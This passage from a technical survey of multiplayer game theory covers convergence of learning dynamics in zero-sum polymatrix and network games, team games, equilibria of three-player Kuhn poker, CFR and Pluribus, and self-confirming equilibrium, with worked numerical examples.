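The strategies at the resting point are then close to a Nash equilibrium, provided the resting point is unique and the regularised game has an equilibrium of a certain kind. In a tree with n players and at most H moves, the players' total gain from deviating is at most ε · n · H · log K, where 1/K is the smallest probability in the reference strategies. Three-player Kuhn poker has at most five moves with two actions at each, so with uniform references the bound is about 10ε. To guarantee a total gain of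 at most 0.1 chips, ε has to be below 0.01, and the proof of convergence then requires an even smaller λ.

Changing the references avoids this conflict, because ε can stay large. If the sequence of resting points converges and the unregularised dynamics have only one resting point, the limit is an exact Nash equilibrium. Lu and colleagues list as a limitation that they have no condition under which the sequence converges. Without such a condition, the theorem does not conflict with the hardness of computing Nash equilibria.

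In the experiments on three- and four-player Kuhn poker, DRDA approached a Nash equilibrium and did better than the other methods. CFR+'s current strategies kept oscillating in both games, although its average strategies converged. A variant of CFR+ that forecasts payoffs settled with three players but oscillated with four. The theorems cannot explain DRDA's success with three players, because every Nash equilibrium is a resting point of the unregularised dynamics and three-player Kuhn poker has a family of equilibria.

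## Games made of two-player contests on a network

The convergence theorems covered so far for game trees outside the two-player zero-sum case require a start close to a strict equilibrium or conditions that are hard to check. Theorems for network zero-sum games require neither. In these games, the players are the nodes of a graph. Each plays a two-player game with every neighbour, using the same strategy against all of them, and earns the sum of the payoffs. All players' payoffs add up to zero whatever strategies they choose. When the two-player games are in normal form, the whole game is usually called a zero-sum polymatrix game.

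The individual contests need not be zero-sum even when the whole game is. In *Zero-sum Polymatrix Games*, Cai, Candogan and colleagues describe a game in which each evader chooses an exit and each inspector inspects one exit in their own district. An inspector wins 1 for each evader they catch, and each evader who escapes wins 1. The payoffs always add up to the number of evaders, so subtracting a constant makes the game zero-sum. But in the contest between one evader and one inspector, the two payoffs add up to 1 if the evader picks an exit in that inspector's district, and 0 otherwise.

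Cai and colleagues proved that one can rewrite any zero-sum polymatrix game so that the payoffs in each contest add up to a constant and every player still earns the same overall. The rewriting changes a player's payoff in each contest by an amount that depends only on that player's own choice, and these amounts add up to zero across the player's contests. With two inspectors, for example, an evader who picks an exit in the second district receives an extra 1 in the contest with the first inspector and loses 1 in the contest with the second. The payoffs then always add up to 1 in the first contest and 0 in the second.

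### What remains of the minimax theorem

In a two-player zero-sum game, a player earns the same amount in every Nash equilibrium. Equilibrium strategies are also the ones that do best in the worst case, and players can combine strategies from different equilibria and still be in equilibrium. Cai and colleagues use two small games to show that all of these properties can fail with three players.

Suppose Ann always shows heads, while Bob and Carol choose between heads and tails. Ann wins 1 from Bob if their coins match and loses 1 to him if they don't. Bob plays the same game with Carol, and wins if their coins match. If Carol shows heads, Bob wins from one neighbour what he loses to the other, so he is indifferent between heads and tails. If he shows tails, Ann loses 1 and Carol wins 1. If he mixes evenly, everyone earns 0 on average. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria with different payoffs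 for Ann and Carol, so neither of them has a fixed value. Carol's safest strategy, mixing evenly, is not part of any equilibrium, because Bob would respond with tails and Carol would then do better by always showing heads.

Now suppose Ann tries to match Bob, Bob tries to match Carol, and Carol tries to match Ann. If all three play heads with the same probability, each is indifferent, so any such probability gives an equilibrium. But if Ann plays tails, as in the all-tails equilibrium, while the others play heads, as in the all-heads one, Carol loses 2 and could win 2 by switching. *On the Uniqueness of Nash Equilibria in Multiagent Matrix Games* (2024) explains why such multiplicity is common by showing that an equilibrium that uses every action can be unique only if the combined strategy space has an even dimension. Here the dimension is three, because each player has one free probability.

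The property that matters for learning still holds. If each player independently draws a strategy from their own marginal distribution in a CCE, the result is a Nash equilibrium.

1. Let wᵢ be what player i earns in the CCE. No fixed strategy would earn player i more than wᵢ against the others' coordinated play.
2. A player's payoff is a sum of two-player terms, so a fixed strategy earns the same whether or not the others coordinate with one another. Against the others' independent strategies, player i therefore earns at most wᵢ.
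3. The wᵢ add up to zero, and so do the payoffs when everyone plays independently. Each player must therefore earn exactly wᵢ, the most they could earn, so nobody gains by deviating.

Step 2 fails in the traffic light game with a third player who pays the drivers, but in a zero-sum polymatrix game, any learning rules with vanishing external regret bring the players' separate averages to a Nash equilibrium. Cai and Daskalakis (2011) regard games with this pairwise structure as essentially the broadest class of many-player constant-sum games for which one can hope for such results, because finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete even in general three-player zero-sum games.

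### A lobby of poker tables

Piliouras and colleagues replaced the normal-form game on each edge with a game tree. Their example is an online lobby for two-player poker, where two users share an edge if they play each other. The stakes differ from table to table, but each user chooses one poker strategy for all their tables.

The description of a game made of two-player contests stays small as players join. If nine players all play two-player Kuhn poker against one another, their 36 contests have 30 endings each, or 1,080 in all, compared with 8.4 billion for nine-player Kuhn poker.

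Because a player uses one strategy at every table, an information set can contain positions from several tables. Bob's information set "I hold the Queen, I checked, and my opponent bet" may include positions at both Ann's table and Carol's. The sequence form then needs an extra condition, which Piliouras and colleagues call consistency. It extends perfect recall across tables by requiring all positions in an information set to follow the same sequence of the player's own earlier information sets and actions. Suppose the software at Carol's table checked for Bob automatically. Bob's contribution to the probability of reaching this information set would be 1 there, but at Ann's table it would be the probability that he chooses to check. The sequence form has only one number for both tables.

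The published definition of a zero-sum network game mistakenly requires each player's payoff to be zero for every combination of plans, which would make the choice of plan irrelevant. The proof uses the weaker condition that all players' payoffs add up to zero.

How much the network adds to the two-player theory depends on these shared information sets. If all players could tell their tables apart at every decision, they could choose a separate strategy for each. A change of strategy at one table would then affect only that table, so each table would have to have a constant total, and the lobby would split into ordinary two-player games. Real poker players usually know whom they are facing, so the model fits best where a player cannot tell opponents apart or has to treat them all alike.

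### Stacking the players into one vector

The proof by Piliouras and colleagues turns the network game into a single two-player game. Let x be a list of all players' sequence-form strategies in order, and let X be the set of all such lists. Let R be a square matrix containing minus each player's payoffs against each neighbour, with zeros for players who don't play each other. For any x and y in X, −xᵀRy is the total the players would earn if each played their part of x against neighbours playing their parts of y.

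If x and y are the same list, this total is simply the sum of all payoffs, so xᵀRx = 0. The key identity extends this to different lists:

xᵀRy + yᵀRx = 0 for all x and y in X.

Piliouras and colleagues prove this by changing one player's strategy at a time. A shorter proof uses the midpoint (x + y)/2, which is also in X. The total is zero there, so expanding it gives ¼(xᵀRx + xᵀRy + yᵀRx + yᵀRy) = 0. The first and last terms are zero, so xᵀRy + yᵀRx = 0.

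The identity is easy to check in a small game whose contests are not zero-sum. Ann and Bob play matching pennies, and so do Bob and Carol, but showing heads raises Bob's payoff by 1 against Ann and lowers it by 1 against Carol. The row player's payoff comes first.

| | Bob: heads | Bob: tails |
|---|---|---|
| Ann: heads | 1, 0 | −1, 1 |
| Ann: tails | −1, 2 | 1, −1 |

| | Carol: heads | Carol: tails |
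|---|---|---|
| Bob: heads | 0, −1 | −2, 1 |
| Bob: tails | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

Let x be "everyone shows heads", and let y be "Ann and Bob show tails, Carol shows heads".

| | Own part of x, neighbours play y | Own part of y, neighbours play x |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | −1 | −1 |
| Bob | 2 + 0 = 2 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Carol | 1 | −1 |
| Total | 2 | −2 |

The players' payoffs sum to zero, although the matrix R plus its transpose is not zero. When Ann and Bob both show heads, for instance, their payoffs add up to 1. Adding the payoffs in this way for each pair of actions leaves +1 for Bob's heads against either action of Ann's and −1 for Bob's heads against either action of Carol's. These remainders cancel because Ann's two probabilities add up to 1 and so do Carol's. In a tree, the remainders cancel because of the flow conditions of the sequence form, so the payoffs sum to zero for strategies but not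 for arbitrary vectors in general.

Suppose two representatives each choose a strategy for every player in the network. The first chooses x and has cost xᵀRy, and the second chooses y and has cost yᵀRx. By the identity, their costs add up to zero. Daskalakis and Papadimitriou had already used two representatives for normal-form games in *On a Network Generalization of the Minmax Theorem*. Their representatives also chose which player to act for, so the construction needed an additional high-stakes game of rock-paper-scissors to make them choose each player with equal probability. That game is unnecessary here because x and y each include a strategy for every player.

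If every player in the network uses optimistic gradient ascent, the squared-distance method from the two-player case, their separate updates together equal one representative's update, because squared distances and payoffs both split into one term per player. If both representatives start from the same list, they always make the same choice. If a representative cannot gain by changing the list, no player can gain by changing only their own part, because the representative could make the same change.

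### The two convergence rates

Let D be the diameter of X, and let ‖R‖ be the largest factor by which R can stretch a vector. The learning rate η must be at most 1/(8‖R‖²), and at most 1. The rate for average play then takes three steps:

1. Because the updates are optimistic, the forecast errors cancel against the movement of the strategies, and the representative's regret is at most D²/η for any number of rounds.
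2. The representative's actual cost is x(t)ᵀRx(t) = 0 in every round.
3. The regret is therefore T times the total that the players could gain by deviating from their average strategies, so this total is at most D²/(ηT).

Convergence of the average strategies does not depend on this particular learning rule. Cai, Luo and colleagues show that in zero-sum polymatrix games, the total that players could gain by each deviating alone from the average strategies equals the sum of their regrets divided by T. The argument uses only linearity, so it also applies when the games on the network are extensive-form. CFR would therefore work too, though it would converge more slowly.

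The result for current play is stronger. Let d be the distance from the current strategies to the nearest Nash equilibrium.

1. In every round, d² falls by at least a fixed multiple of the squared distance that the players move, apart from a small correction that the proof carries along.
2. If the players could still gain something by deviating, they move by at least an amount proportional to η times that gain.
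3. The gain is at least a fixed multiple of d. The equilibria are the lists that satisfy a finite number of linear inequalities, each of which rules out a gain from one combination of plans. A list at distance d from all equilibria violates at least one of them by an amount proportional to d.

Together, these steps show that d² shrinks by a constant factor per round. In the theorem,

d²(t) ≤ 64 · d²(1) · (1 + ρ)^(−t), where ρ = min{16η²c²/81, 1/2},

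and c is the constant that comes from step 3. Unlike the linear rate of Lee and colleagues for the dilated Optimistic Hedge, this one does not require a unique equilibrium, which matters in a class where uniqueness is rare.

The theorem gives no formula for c, which depends on the game and may be tiny. Even without a value for c, an example shows that the guarantee is weak. Suppose 20 players sit in a ring and each tries to match the coin of the next player. Then ‖R‖ is 4 and η is at most 1/128. Because the proof's c is below 1, ρ is below 0.000012, and the bound on d² takes more than 57,000 rounds to halve.

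A second argument that play settles applies to more games. In a network zero-sum game, the sum of the players' regrets is never negative, because it equals the number of rounds, T, times the total amount the players could gain by deviating from their average strategies. Optimistic rules also keep this sum below a constant minus the total squared movement of the strategies. The total squared movement is therefore bounded, so the change in strategies from one round to the next must shrink toward zero. *On Last-Iterate Convergence Beyond Zero-Sum Games* (2022) lists other games where the sum of regrets cannot be negative, including polymatrix games whose contests are only strategically equivalent to zero-sum games.

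### Experiments and the effect of more players

Piliouras and colleagues tested average play in a 20-player network with matching pennies on every edge, a random four-player game, and a five-player network of Kuhn poker. They tested current play in random games with three and four players and in the same Kuhn network. Both converged in every test.

These tests are small. The random games use 3 × 3 payoff matrices, which allow little more than one decision per player, so Kuhn poker is the only test with a real game tree. Piliouras and colleagues limited each player to two tables to save time, and they searched for the learning rate that converged fastest in each simulation. The experiments therefore show how a well-tuned method performs, but they do not test the theorem's own learning rate.

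Convergence slowed drastically as the number of players grew. The four-player random game took much longer than the three-player one, and in networks where each player played matching pennies against two others, 20 players took far longer than four. In larger trees such as Leduc poker, whose sequence-form vectors have 337 entries, simulating several players was hard.

The ring of matching pennies shows one cause of the slowdown. Near an equilibrium, a player's gradient depends on the difference between the two neighbours' probabilities of showing heads. In a ring of 20, a deviation can spread around the ring as a long wave, so that a player's two neighbours differ only slightly and the gradients are weak. The longest wave produces gradients about 0.31 times as strong as the strongest, which come from a wave that repeats every four players. Optimistic play damps a wave at a rate proportional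 to the square of its gradient strength, so the longest wave takes about ten times as many rounds to die out. A larger learning rate doesn't help much, because it would make the four-player wave unstable. In a ring of four, all the waves that the players can correct produce gradients of the same strength.

The averaging shortcut from the previous section also works in network games and avoids the unknown constant c. Cai, Luo and colleagues prove that, with this shortcut, current play in zero-sum polymatrix games has an error of order (log d)/T after T rounds, where d is the number of actions.

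The same calculation works for game trees if the private rule is Optimistic Hedge over plans. In an example with four players, two always move first in Kuhn poker, and each of them plays against both of the others. In round T, the total that the four could gain by deviating is at most about 240/T chips, or about 0.01 chips after 24,000 rounds. This bound shrinks more slowly than a geometric one, but all its constants are known.

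Neither result applies to positions that involve three players at once. In these network games, a bet at one table never forces a decision at another, and no player has to guess how two opponents' hidden cards combine. Three-player Kuhn poker does have positions that involve all three players, so the theorem does not explain why DRDA converged there.

### Networks whose state changes

Markov games can also have a network structure. *Multi-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Networked Separable Interactions* (Park, Zhang and Ozdaglar, 2023) describes a fashion game in which conformists want to match their neighbours' clothes and rebels want to differ. A public state records whether light or dark colours are in fashion, and influencers shift it over time.

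A player's current choice also affects future payoffs, which must split into pairwise terms too. Park and colleagues proved that, with more than two players, this restricts how the state can change. In each round, chance picks one controller, with odds that depend only on the current state, and only that player's action affects the probabilities of the next state. Every possible controller must be a neighbour of all the other players. If no player neighbours all the others, actions cannot influence the state.

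Under these conditions, a CCE whose recommendations depend only on the current state still becomes a Nash equilibrium when each player draws their action independently. If the CCE has error ε, the Nash equilibrium has error at most (n + 1)ε/(1 − γ), where n is the number of players and γ is the factor by which they discount the next round. With three players and γ = 0.9, that is 40ε. Kalogiannis and Panageas (2023), in *Zero-sum Polymatrix Markov Games*, proved a similar result for games in which the graph changes from state to state, and used it to find approximate Nash equilibria efficiently.

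In an infinitely long game, however, finding the CCE may itself be hard if players must behave the same way every time they return to a state. Park and colleagues proved that the problem is PPAD-hard, even for a constant error and γ = 1/2, when the network contains a triangle or a path of three edges. The only connected networks without either are stars, in which one central player faces all the others.

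The proof starts from a turn-based two-player game with arbitrary payoffs and adds a third player whose payoff offsets the sum of the other two. In the traffic light game, such a player did not fit into pairwise contests because the offsetting payoff depended on both drivers' choices together. When players take turns, only one player's choice matters in each round, so the offsetting payoff can be assigned to a single edge of the network.

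In star networks, Park and colleagues showed that fictitious play, in which players respond to estimates of how others play, based on past play, converges to a Nash equilibrium with fixed behaviour in each state. For other networks, they gave methods with guaranteed rates for strategies that may change over time. The hardness does not affect the lobby of poker tables, where every game ends and no position comes up twice. But unlike the lobby, the Markov model has no private cards, because all players see the state.

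### Teams and forgetful players

Some games with many players are zero-sum between two teams. Teammates share a payoff but not their information, as in bridge or poker with colluding players. Suppose Ann and Bob play as a team against Carol. All three choose heads or tails at the same time, and the team wins 1 from Carol if Ann and Bob choose the same side and Carol chooses the other.

If Ann and Bob can toss a shared coin before the game, they can always choose the same side. Carol guesses it half the time, so the team earns 1/2. If they have to randomise separately, the most they can guarantee is 1/4, by each choosing heads or tails with equal probability. This strategy is part of a team-maxmin equilibrium, the best Nash equilibrium for a team without coordination. Everyone showing heads is also a Nash equilibrium. The team earns 0 in it, but neither Ann nor Bob can gain by switching alone.

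*Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games* (2023) notes that the team-maxmin value is unique, but the value of the worst equilibrium can be far from it. Players who learn separately can still get stuck at a bad equilibrium. For example, if all three players always show heads, none of them has any regret, and the team's payoff can stay at 0 forever.

*Computational Results for Extensive-Form Adversarial Team Games* (2017) extended the team-maxmin equilibrium to extensive-form games, where teammates can coordinate in several ways, depending on when they can communicate. The usual assumption is that they agree on a joint plan before the game and cannot communicate afterwards, as in *Computing Ex Ante Coordinated Team-Maxmin Equilibria in Zero-Sum Multiplayer Extensive-Form Games* (2020). The team then acts as one player who chooses a distribution over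 joint plans, which makes the game two-player zero-sum again, but the number of joint plans makes it hard to solve. In three-player Kuhn poker with four cards, each player has 16 information sets, so a team of two has 2³², or about 4.3 billion, joint plans.

The sequence form cannot shrink this number as it does for a single player, because the team has imperfect recall. The team knows Ann's card when she moves but has in effect forgotten it by the time Bob moves. Mixed and behaviour strategies are therefore no longer equivalent. Ann and Bob earn 1/2 with a mixed strategy but only 1/4 with a behaviour strategy, which randomises separately at each decision.

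*Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) converts a team game into an equivalent game with perfect recall. It replaces each team with a coordinator who knows only what every member of the team knows. The coordinator gives an instruction for each information set the member to move might be in, and that member follows the one that applies. Ordinary no-regret methods such as CFR then work on the converted game, and average play approaches a Nash equilibrium between the coordinators.

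The price is the number of possible instructions, which grows with k, a measure of how much teammates' information differs. By merging situations that are the same for the coordinator, Carminati and colleagues keep the size of the representation to the order of

H · (b + 1)^(k+1),

where H is the number of positions in the original tree and b is the largest number of actions at any decision. With two actions per decision, the last factor is 27 for k = 2 and 177,147 for k = 10. In their experiments, the method was much faster than earlier ones when k was low.

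Some extra computation of this kind seems unavoidable. Finding a Nash equilibrium in mixed strategies is NP-hard here, whereas it takes polynomial time in a two-player zero-sum game with perfect recall. Carminati and colleagues also proved that, if the exponential-time hypothesis is true, no method can avoid the dependence on b, even when only one player is forgetful.

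## Poker with three or more players

Poker with three or more players at one table is not a network of two-player contests, so the theorems on network games do not cover it, and self-play is guaranteed only to lead to a CCE. Nevertheless, Brown and Sandholm (2019), in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, reported that their program Pluribus, which learned by self-play, beat professionals at six-player no-limit Texas hold'em. They did not aim for a Nash equilibrium, partly because an equilibrium strategy protects a player much less when there are several opponents.

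### Why an equilibrium strategy can lose

With three players, an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees its equilibrium payoff, because two opponents acting together can do harm that neither could do alone. Abou Risk and Szafron (2010), in *Using Counterfactual Regret Minimization to Create Competitive Multiplayer Poker Agents*, describe a game in which three players each stake 1 and secretly choose heads or tails. If all three agree, they take their stakes back. Otherwise, the two who agree split the third player's stake. It is a Nash equilibrium for everyone to choose at random with equal odds, and each player then earns 0 on average.

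Now suppose two of them switch to always choosing heads. The third, who still chooses at random, loses 1/2 a round on average, and the other two gain 1/4 each. The arrangement needs no enforcement, because if only one of the two switched to tails, that player would lose on average. Abou Risk and Szafron conclude that an equilibrium strategy does not maximise a player's worst-case payoff. In this game it does, since any other mixture has a lower worst-case payoff, but that maximum is only −1/2, well below the equilibrium payoff.

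In network games, strategies from different equilibria do not always form an equilibrium when combined. Brown and Sandholm use the example of the Lemonade Stand Game, in which each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. Every evenly spaced arrangement is an equilibrium, so if each player chooses one independently, the players will almost certainly not be evenly spaced.

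### A family of equilibria in three-player Kuhn poker

In three-player Kuhn poker, with cards numbered 1 to 4, a strategy profile consists of 48 probabilities, one for each information set. *A Parameterized Family of Equilibrium Profiles for Three-Player Kuhn Poker* (Szafron, Gibson and Sturtevant, 2013) derives a family of profiles from strategies found by a version of CFR and proves by hand that they are equilibria. Simple reasoning fixes 21 of the probabilities. For example, a player should never call with the 1 and should always call with the 4.

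In every equilibrium of the family, player 1 begins by checking. Player 2 then bets with some probability when holding the 1 and some probability when holding the 2. Let β be the larger of these probabilities, which can be anything up to 1/4. Per hand, player 1 loses (1/2 + β)/24 chips on average, player 2 loses 1/48, and player 3 wins (1 + β)/24. By raising β, player 2 therefore moves money from player 1 to player 3 without affecting player 2's payoff.

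The simplest case shows how. Suppose player 2 bets the 2 with probability β and never bets the 1.

1. Player 1 holds the 3 and faces player 2's bet after player 3 has folded. Calling earns 4 chips more than folding if player 2 has the 2, and 1 chip less if player 2 has the 4.
2. Player 3 never folds the 4, so there is one possible deal in which player 2 has the 2 and two in which player 2 has the 4. In equilibrium player 1 is indifferent, which requires player 2 to bet the 4 with probability 2β.
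3. Summed over all 24 deals, always betting the 2 instead of checking it would move one chip from player 3 to player 1. Always betting the 4 would move one chip the other way. Player 2's total would stay the same in both cases.
4. Since player 2 bets the 4 twice as often, player 1 loses β chips to player 3 over the 24 deals.

The family also contains equilibria that are incompatible, so a player can lose chips when players follow different ones. In some, player 3 bluffs half the time with the 2 after two checks and never with the 1. In others, player 3 bluffs with the 1 and never with the 2, so player 2 can call an eighth of the time when holding the 2 without losing by it. If player 2 does so but player 3 follows an equilibrium of the first kind, player 3 bets only with the 4, because player 2 holds the only bluffing card, and each of these calls loses an extra chip.

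| Strategies | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium with β = 0 | −0.021 | −0.021 | 0.042 |
| Equilibrium with β = 1/4 | −0.031 | −0.021 | 0.052 |
| Parts from different equilibria | −0.021 | −0.031 | 0.052 |

The combination in the last row is not an equilibrium, because player 2 would gain by never calling with the 2. If the opponents also play strategies from the family, player 2 can avoid the risk and guarantee −1/48 by betting the 1 and the 2 equally often, and player 3 can guarantee 1/24 by never bluffing with the 1.

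Szafron and colleagues leave open whether the game has other equilibria. Billingham (2018), in *Equilibrium solutions of three player Kuhn poker with N>3 cards*, computed equilibria for different pot sizes and found that their structure is very complex even with few cards.

### CFR with three players

Abou Risk and Szafron ran CFR for 100 million rounds on small three-player games, then calculated how much each player could gain by deviating from the resulting strategies. In three-player Kuhn poker, the average gain was only 0.0017 antes per hand. Their reported payoffs are almost exactly twice those of the equilibrium with β = 0.155, so it is likely that they used a different unit and that CFR had found one member of the family of equilibria.

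In three-player Leduc poker, the average gain was 0.12 antes, and for years researchers took this as evidence that CFR fails there. MacQueen and Wright (2023), in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*, repeated the test with 30 runs of only 10,000 rounds each, and no player could gain more than 0.017 in any of them. They do not explain the difference. Their results and the 2025 experiments with DRDA in three- and four-player Kuhn poker suggest that self-play often finds an equilibrium in small poker games, although no theorem guarantees this.

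Three-player limit hold'em has about 10²⁴ game states, so Abou Risk and Szafron had to group similar hands together. One of their programs classified hands only as above or below average in each betting round. Another used 16 groups but did not store the groups from earlier rounds. Other researchers had extended fictitious play to solve a three-player hold'em game in which players either fold or bet everything, but that approach needs fast best-response calculations, and limit hold'em is too large for them.

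The two researchers tested their programs in a tournament with seven entrants, including Poki, which had won the multiplayer event of the 2008 Computer Poker Competition, and three simple programs that ignored their cards. Every group of three played 1.2 million hands, with each set of cards dealt in all six seating orders to reduce the effect of luck. The two-group program won the most overall, 530 thousandths of a big blind (a compulsory opening bet) per hand, while Poki won 327. But when the two-group program played only against two versions of the 16-group program, it lost 98 and the others won about 50 each. It exploited weak players well but did poorly against strong ones, so a single win rate is not a reliable measure of strength in a three-player game. The 16-group program later won both three-player events at the 2009 competition.

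### Avoiding dominated play

Gibson's *Regret Minimization in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2013) offers a partial explanation for such results. A strategy is strictly dominated if another strategy does better whatever the opponents do. It is iteratively dominated if this becomes true once players stop using other dominated strategies. A CCE can include dominated strategies. In one of Gibson's examples, the mediator recommends a strictly dominated action a quarter of the time.

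Regret matching does rule out iteratively strictly dominated actions in normal-form games. If another strategy beats an action by at least ε in every round, the action's total regret falls behind that of the better strategy by at least εT over T rounds. The better strategy's regret grows more slowly than T, so the action's regret eventually becomes and stays negative, and regret matching stops playing it. The same argument then applies to the smaller game that remains.

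In a game tree, CFR drops iteratively dominated actions if opponents reach the decision often enough for the player to learn from it, and if situations where a player has no action with positive regret become rare. Gibson could not prove that the second condition holds, but it held in runs on simplified three-player hold'em.

In two-player Kuhn poker, avoiding such errors is nearly enough to play well. Calling a bet with the Jack and folding the King are dominated, and once the second player avoids both, betting the Queen is also dominated for the first player. In a small tournament, Gibson entered a strategy that avoided these errors but otherwise played at random. It broke even against three equilibrium strategies and had the highest total winnings. It is unclear how much this explains in hold'em, where nobody can identify the dominated actions beyond obvious ones such as folding the best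 hand.

The average of a player's strategies can still be dominated. Suppose that the first player's action A earns 3 against the opponent's action a and 0 against b, that B earns the reverse, and that C always earns 2. If the players alternate between (A, a) and (B, b), the first player earns 3 in every round and has no regret. But mixing A and B equally earns 1.5 whatever the opponent plays, which is less than the 2 that C earns.

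Gibson therefore suggested using CFR's current strategy in games with more than two players, where no theorem supports the average. He tested this on the program that had won the three-player events of the 2012 competition with an average strategy. After 20 days of computing, the average strategy won 25 thousandths of a big blind per hand against earlier champions. The current strategy did better after five days and needed half the memory.

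### Pluribus

Pluribus learned a strategy for a simplified version of six-player no-limit hold'em through self-play, using a variant of CFR that samples the game tree. Training took eight days on one server and would have cost about $144 at the cloud prices of the time. During play, it searched for a better strategy for the situation at hand. It did not adapt to its opponents' habits.

In one experiment, a single copy of Pluribus played 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time, from a pool of 13 who had each won at least $1 million. It won 47.7 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 25.0. In another, Chris Ferguson and Darren Elias each played 5,000 hands alone against five copies of Pluribus. They lost an average of 32.7 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 14.9.

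Brown and Sandholm's one-tailed tests gave p-values of 0.028 and 0.014. A two-sided 95% interval for the win rate against five professionals would run from −1 to 97. The sample was barely large enough to show that Pluribus was winning, even after a statistical technique had reduced the variance by a factor of about nine.

The experiment with five copies at the table matches the situation in the definition of Nash equilibrium, because everyone except the professional kept to the strategies from self-play. Neither professional found a profitable way to deviate, although a human player is a much weaker test than a calculated best response. In the other experiment, a single copy faced five humans who all departed from the self-play strategies at once, and a Nash equilibrium guarantees nothing in that case. The organisers asked the professionals not to collude, so the experiment did not test a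 joint attack like the one in the coin game.

### Games that are almost networks

MacQueen and Wright looked for a property of a game that would make self-play strategies safe against new opponents. They call the possible loss vulnerability, defined as the difference between what a player earns when everyone uses their own average strategy from self-play and the least the player could earn if the others changed to any independent strategies.

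The property is based on constant-sum polymatrix games, in which the two players' payoffs in each pairwise contest always add up to a fixed number. A game is δ-constant-sum polymatrix if some constant-sum polymatrix game gives every player a payoff within δ of their payoff in the original game, whatever strategies the players choose.

A small δ is not enough to protect a player. In an example called Offense-Defense, players 1 and 2 can each attack the other or attack player 0, who can relax or defend. Attacking someone who is not fighting back wins β from them. It is an equilibrium for players 1 and 2 to attack each other while player 0 relaxes. Neither attacker gains by switching to player 0 alone, because they would win β from player 0 and lose β to the other attacker. But if both switch, player 0 loses 2β. Player 0 is therefore as exposed as the third player in the coin game, even though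 Offense-Defense consists entirely of constant-sum contests.

The equilibrium is fragile because relaxing is safe only while players 1 and 2 keep each other busy. MacQueen and Wright therefore also require subgame stability. In every approximate equilibrium of the polymatrix game, no player may be able to gain more than γ in any single contest, considered on its own. In Offense-Defense, γ is β. Under both conditions, with n players, vulnerability is at most

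(n − 1)γ + 2δ.

1. Replacing the real game with the polymatrix game changes each of the two payoffs in the definition of vulnerability by at most δ, or 2δ in total.
2. Self-play leads to a CCE of the real game. The players' separate averages are then a Nash equilibrium of the polymatrix game, up to an error of 2nδ.
3. By subgame stability, an opponent could gain at most γ in their contest with the player. The payoffs there have a constant sum, so the player can lose at most γ.
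4. The opponents affect the player only through separate contests, so they gain nothing by coordinating, and n − 1 of them can cost the player at most (n − 1)γ.

The bound is useless for the coin game because it is as large as the whole range of payoffs. The game treats all players and both sides of the coin alike, so the closest constant-sum polymatrix game pays every player −1/4 whatever happens. Payoffs in the coin game run from −1 to 1/2, so δ is 3/4 and the bound is 1.5.

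Few real games satisfy the conditions everywhere, so MacQueen and Wright also proved a version that needs them only for the strategies that self-play produces. A game restricted to those strategies can be much simpler than the full game. In one of their examples, a player's payoff changes only if two opponents both fold, which no sum of two-player payoffs can reproduce. But folding is dominated, and without it the game splits exactly into two-player constant-sum games. This version of the result protects a player only against opponents who also learned by self-play.

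They tested this version on three-player Leduc poker. For each of 30 trials, they ran CFR+ 30 times from slightly different starting points and fitted a polymatrix game to the resulting strategies. δ averaged 0.009 and γ averaged 0.004, in a game where a player can lose 13 chips in one hand. The bound was between 1.9 and 3.1 times the largest loss they observed when they combined strategies from different runs. In a small version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game where players need a shared code for their hints, separate runs produced incompatible codes. There δ was 0.5, and the bound of 1 matched the actual loss.

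The Leduc test was fairly mild because the strategies in each trial were similar. The probabilities they gave to the game's endings differed by at most 26% in total variation, where 0% means identical and 100% means no overlap. The test did not cover opponents who play very differently.

The result does not yet cover full-size poker. MacQueen and Wright conjecture that strong hold'em players, human or machine, stay in a part of the game where δ and γ are small, but the game is too large for them to check. Even if the conjecture is true, it would not protect a program from opponents who leave that part of the game on purpose.

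## Learning when players see only the moves that were made

In an extensive-form game, players see only the path that play took, so a player who never enters some part of the game gets no evidence about how the others would play there. To get that evidence, the player has to go there, which may lower their payoff. In a normal-form game, a player who has seen what everyone did can work out what each of their own other actions would have earned. Fudenberg and Levine (2016), in *Whither Game Theory?*, call this passive learning, because what players do has no effect on what they see.

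### Beliefs that meet no contrary evidence

Fudenberg and Levine (1993), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, described the strategies that such learning can settle on. In a self-confirming equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to their beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct at every information set that play reaches. Beliefs about moves at other information sets may be wrong. Every Nash equilibrium is self-confirming, because the players' beliefs are then correct at every information set. The converse holds when all players move at once, because play then reaches every information set.

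Fudenberg and Levine's example is a simplified model of the US Federal Reserve in the 1960s. The Fed chooses high or low inflation, and the public responds with high or low unemployment. The Fed gets 2 if unemployment is low and another 1 if inflation is low. The public always prefers low unemployment, so choosing low inflation would give the Fed 3. But if the Fed believes that low inflation would bring high unemployment, and so a payoff of only 1, it chooses high inflation, gets 2, and never sees how the public would have responded to low inflation.

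Fudenberg and Levine report that Sargent, Williams and Zha, whose work inspired the model, think a resting point cannot explain why inflation accelerated in the 1970s and fell in the 1980s. These three prefer a model in which the Fed keeps learning, partly because even a period of high inflation produces some relevant data.

Self-confirming equilibrium still rules out many outcomes. For example, if two traders bet against each other only because their opinions differ, they cannot both be right, and the loser will notice, so such trade does not last. *Learning and Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2009) cites this as a case where a classic result needs only correct beliefs about the path of play.

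### Why the third player matters

The Fed is mistaken, yet the outcome is one that a Nash equilibrium could produce. If the public really planned to answer low inflation with high unemployment, high inflation would be the Fed's best choice, and the plan would cost the public nothing because it never comes into play. The same reasoning works for any two-player game in which each player has a single belief about the other:

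1. Give each player the strategy that the other believes they are using.
2. Beliefs are correct on the path, so play follows the same path as before and the payoffs don't change.
3. Each player's original strategy was a best response to their belief about the other, and that belief is now true. The new strategy earns the same against it, so it is a best response too.

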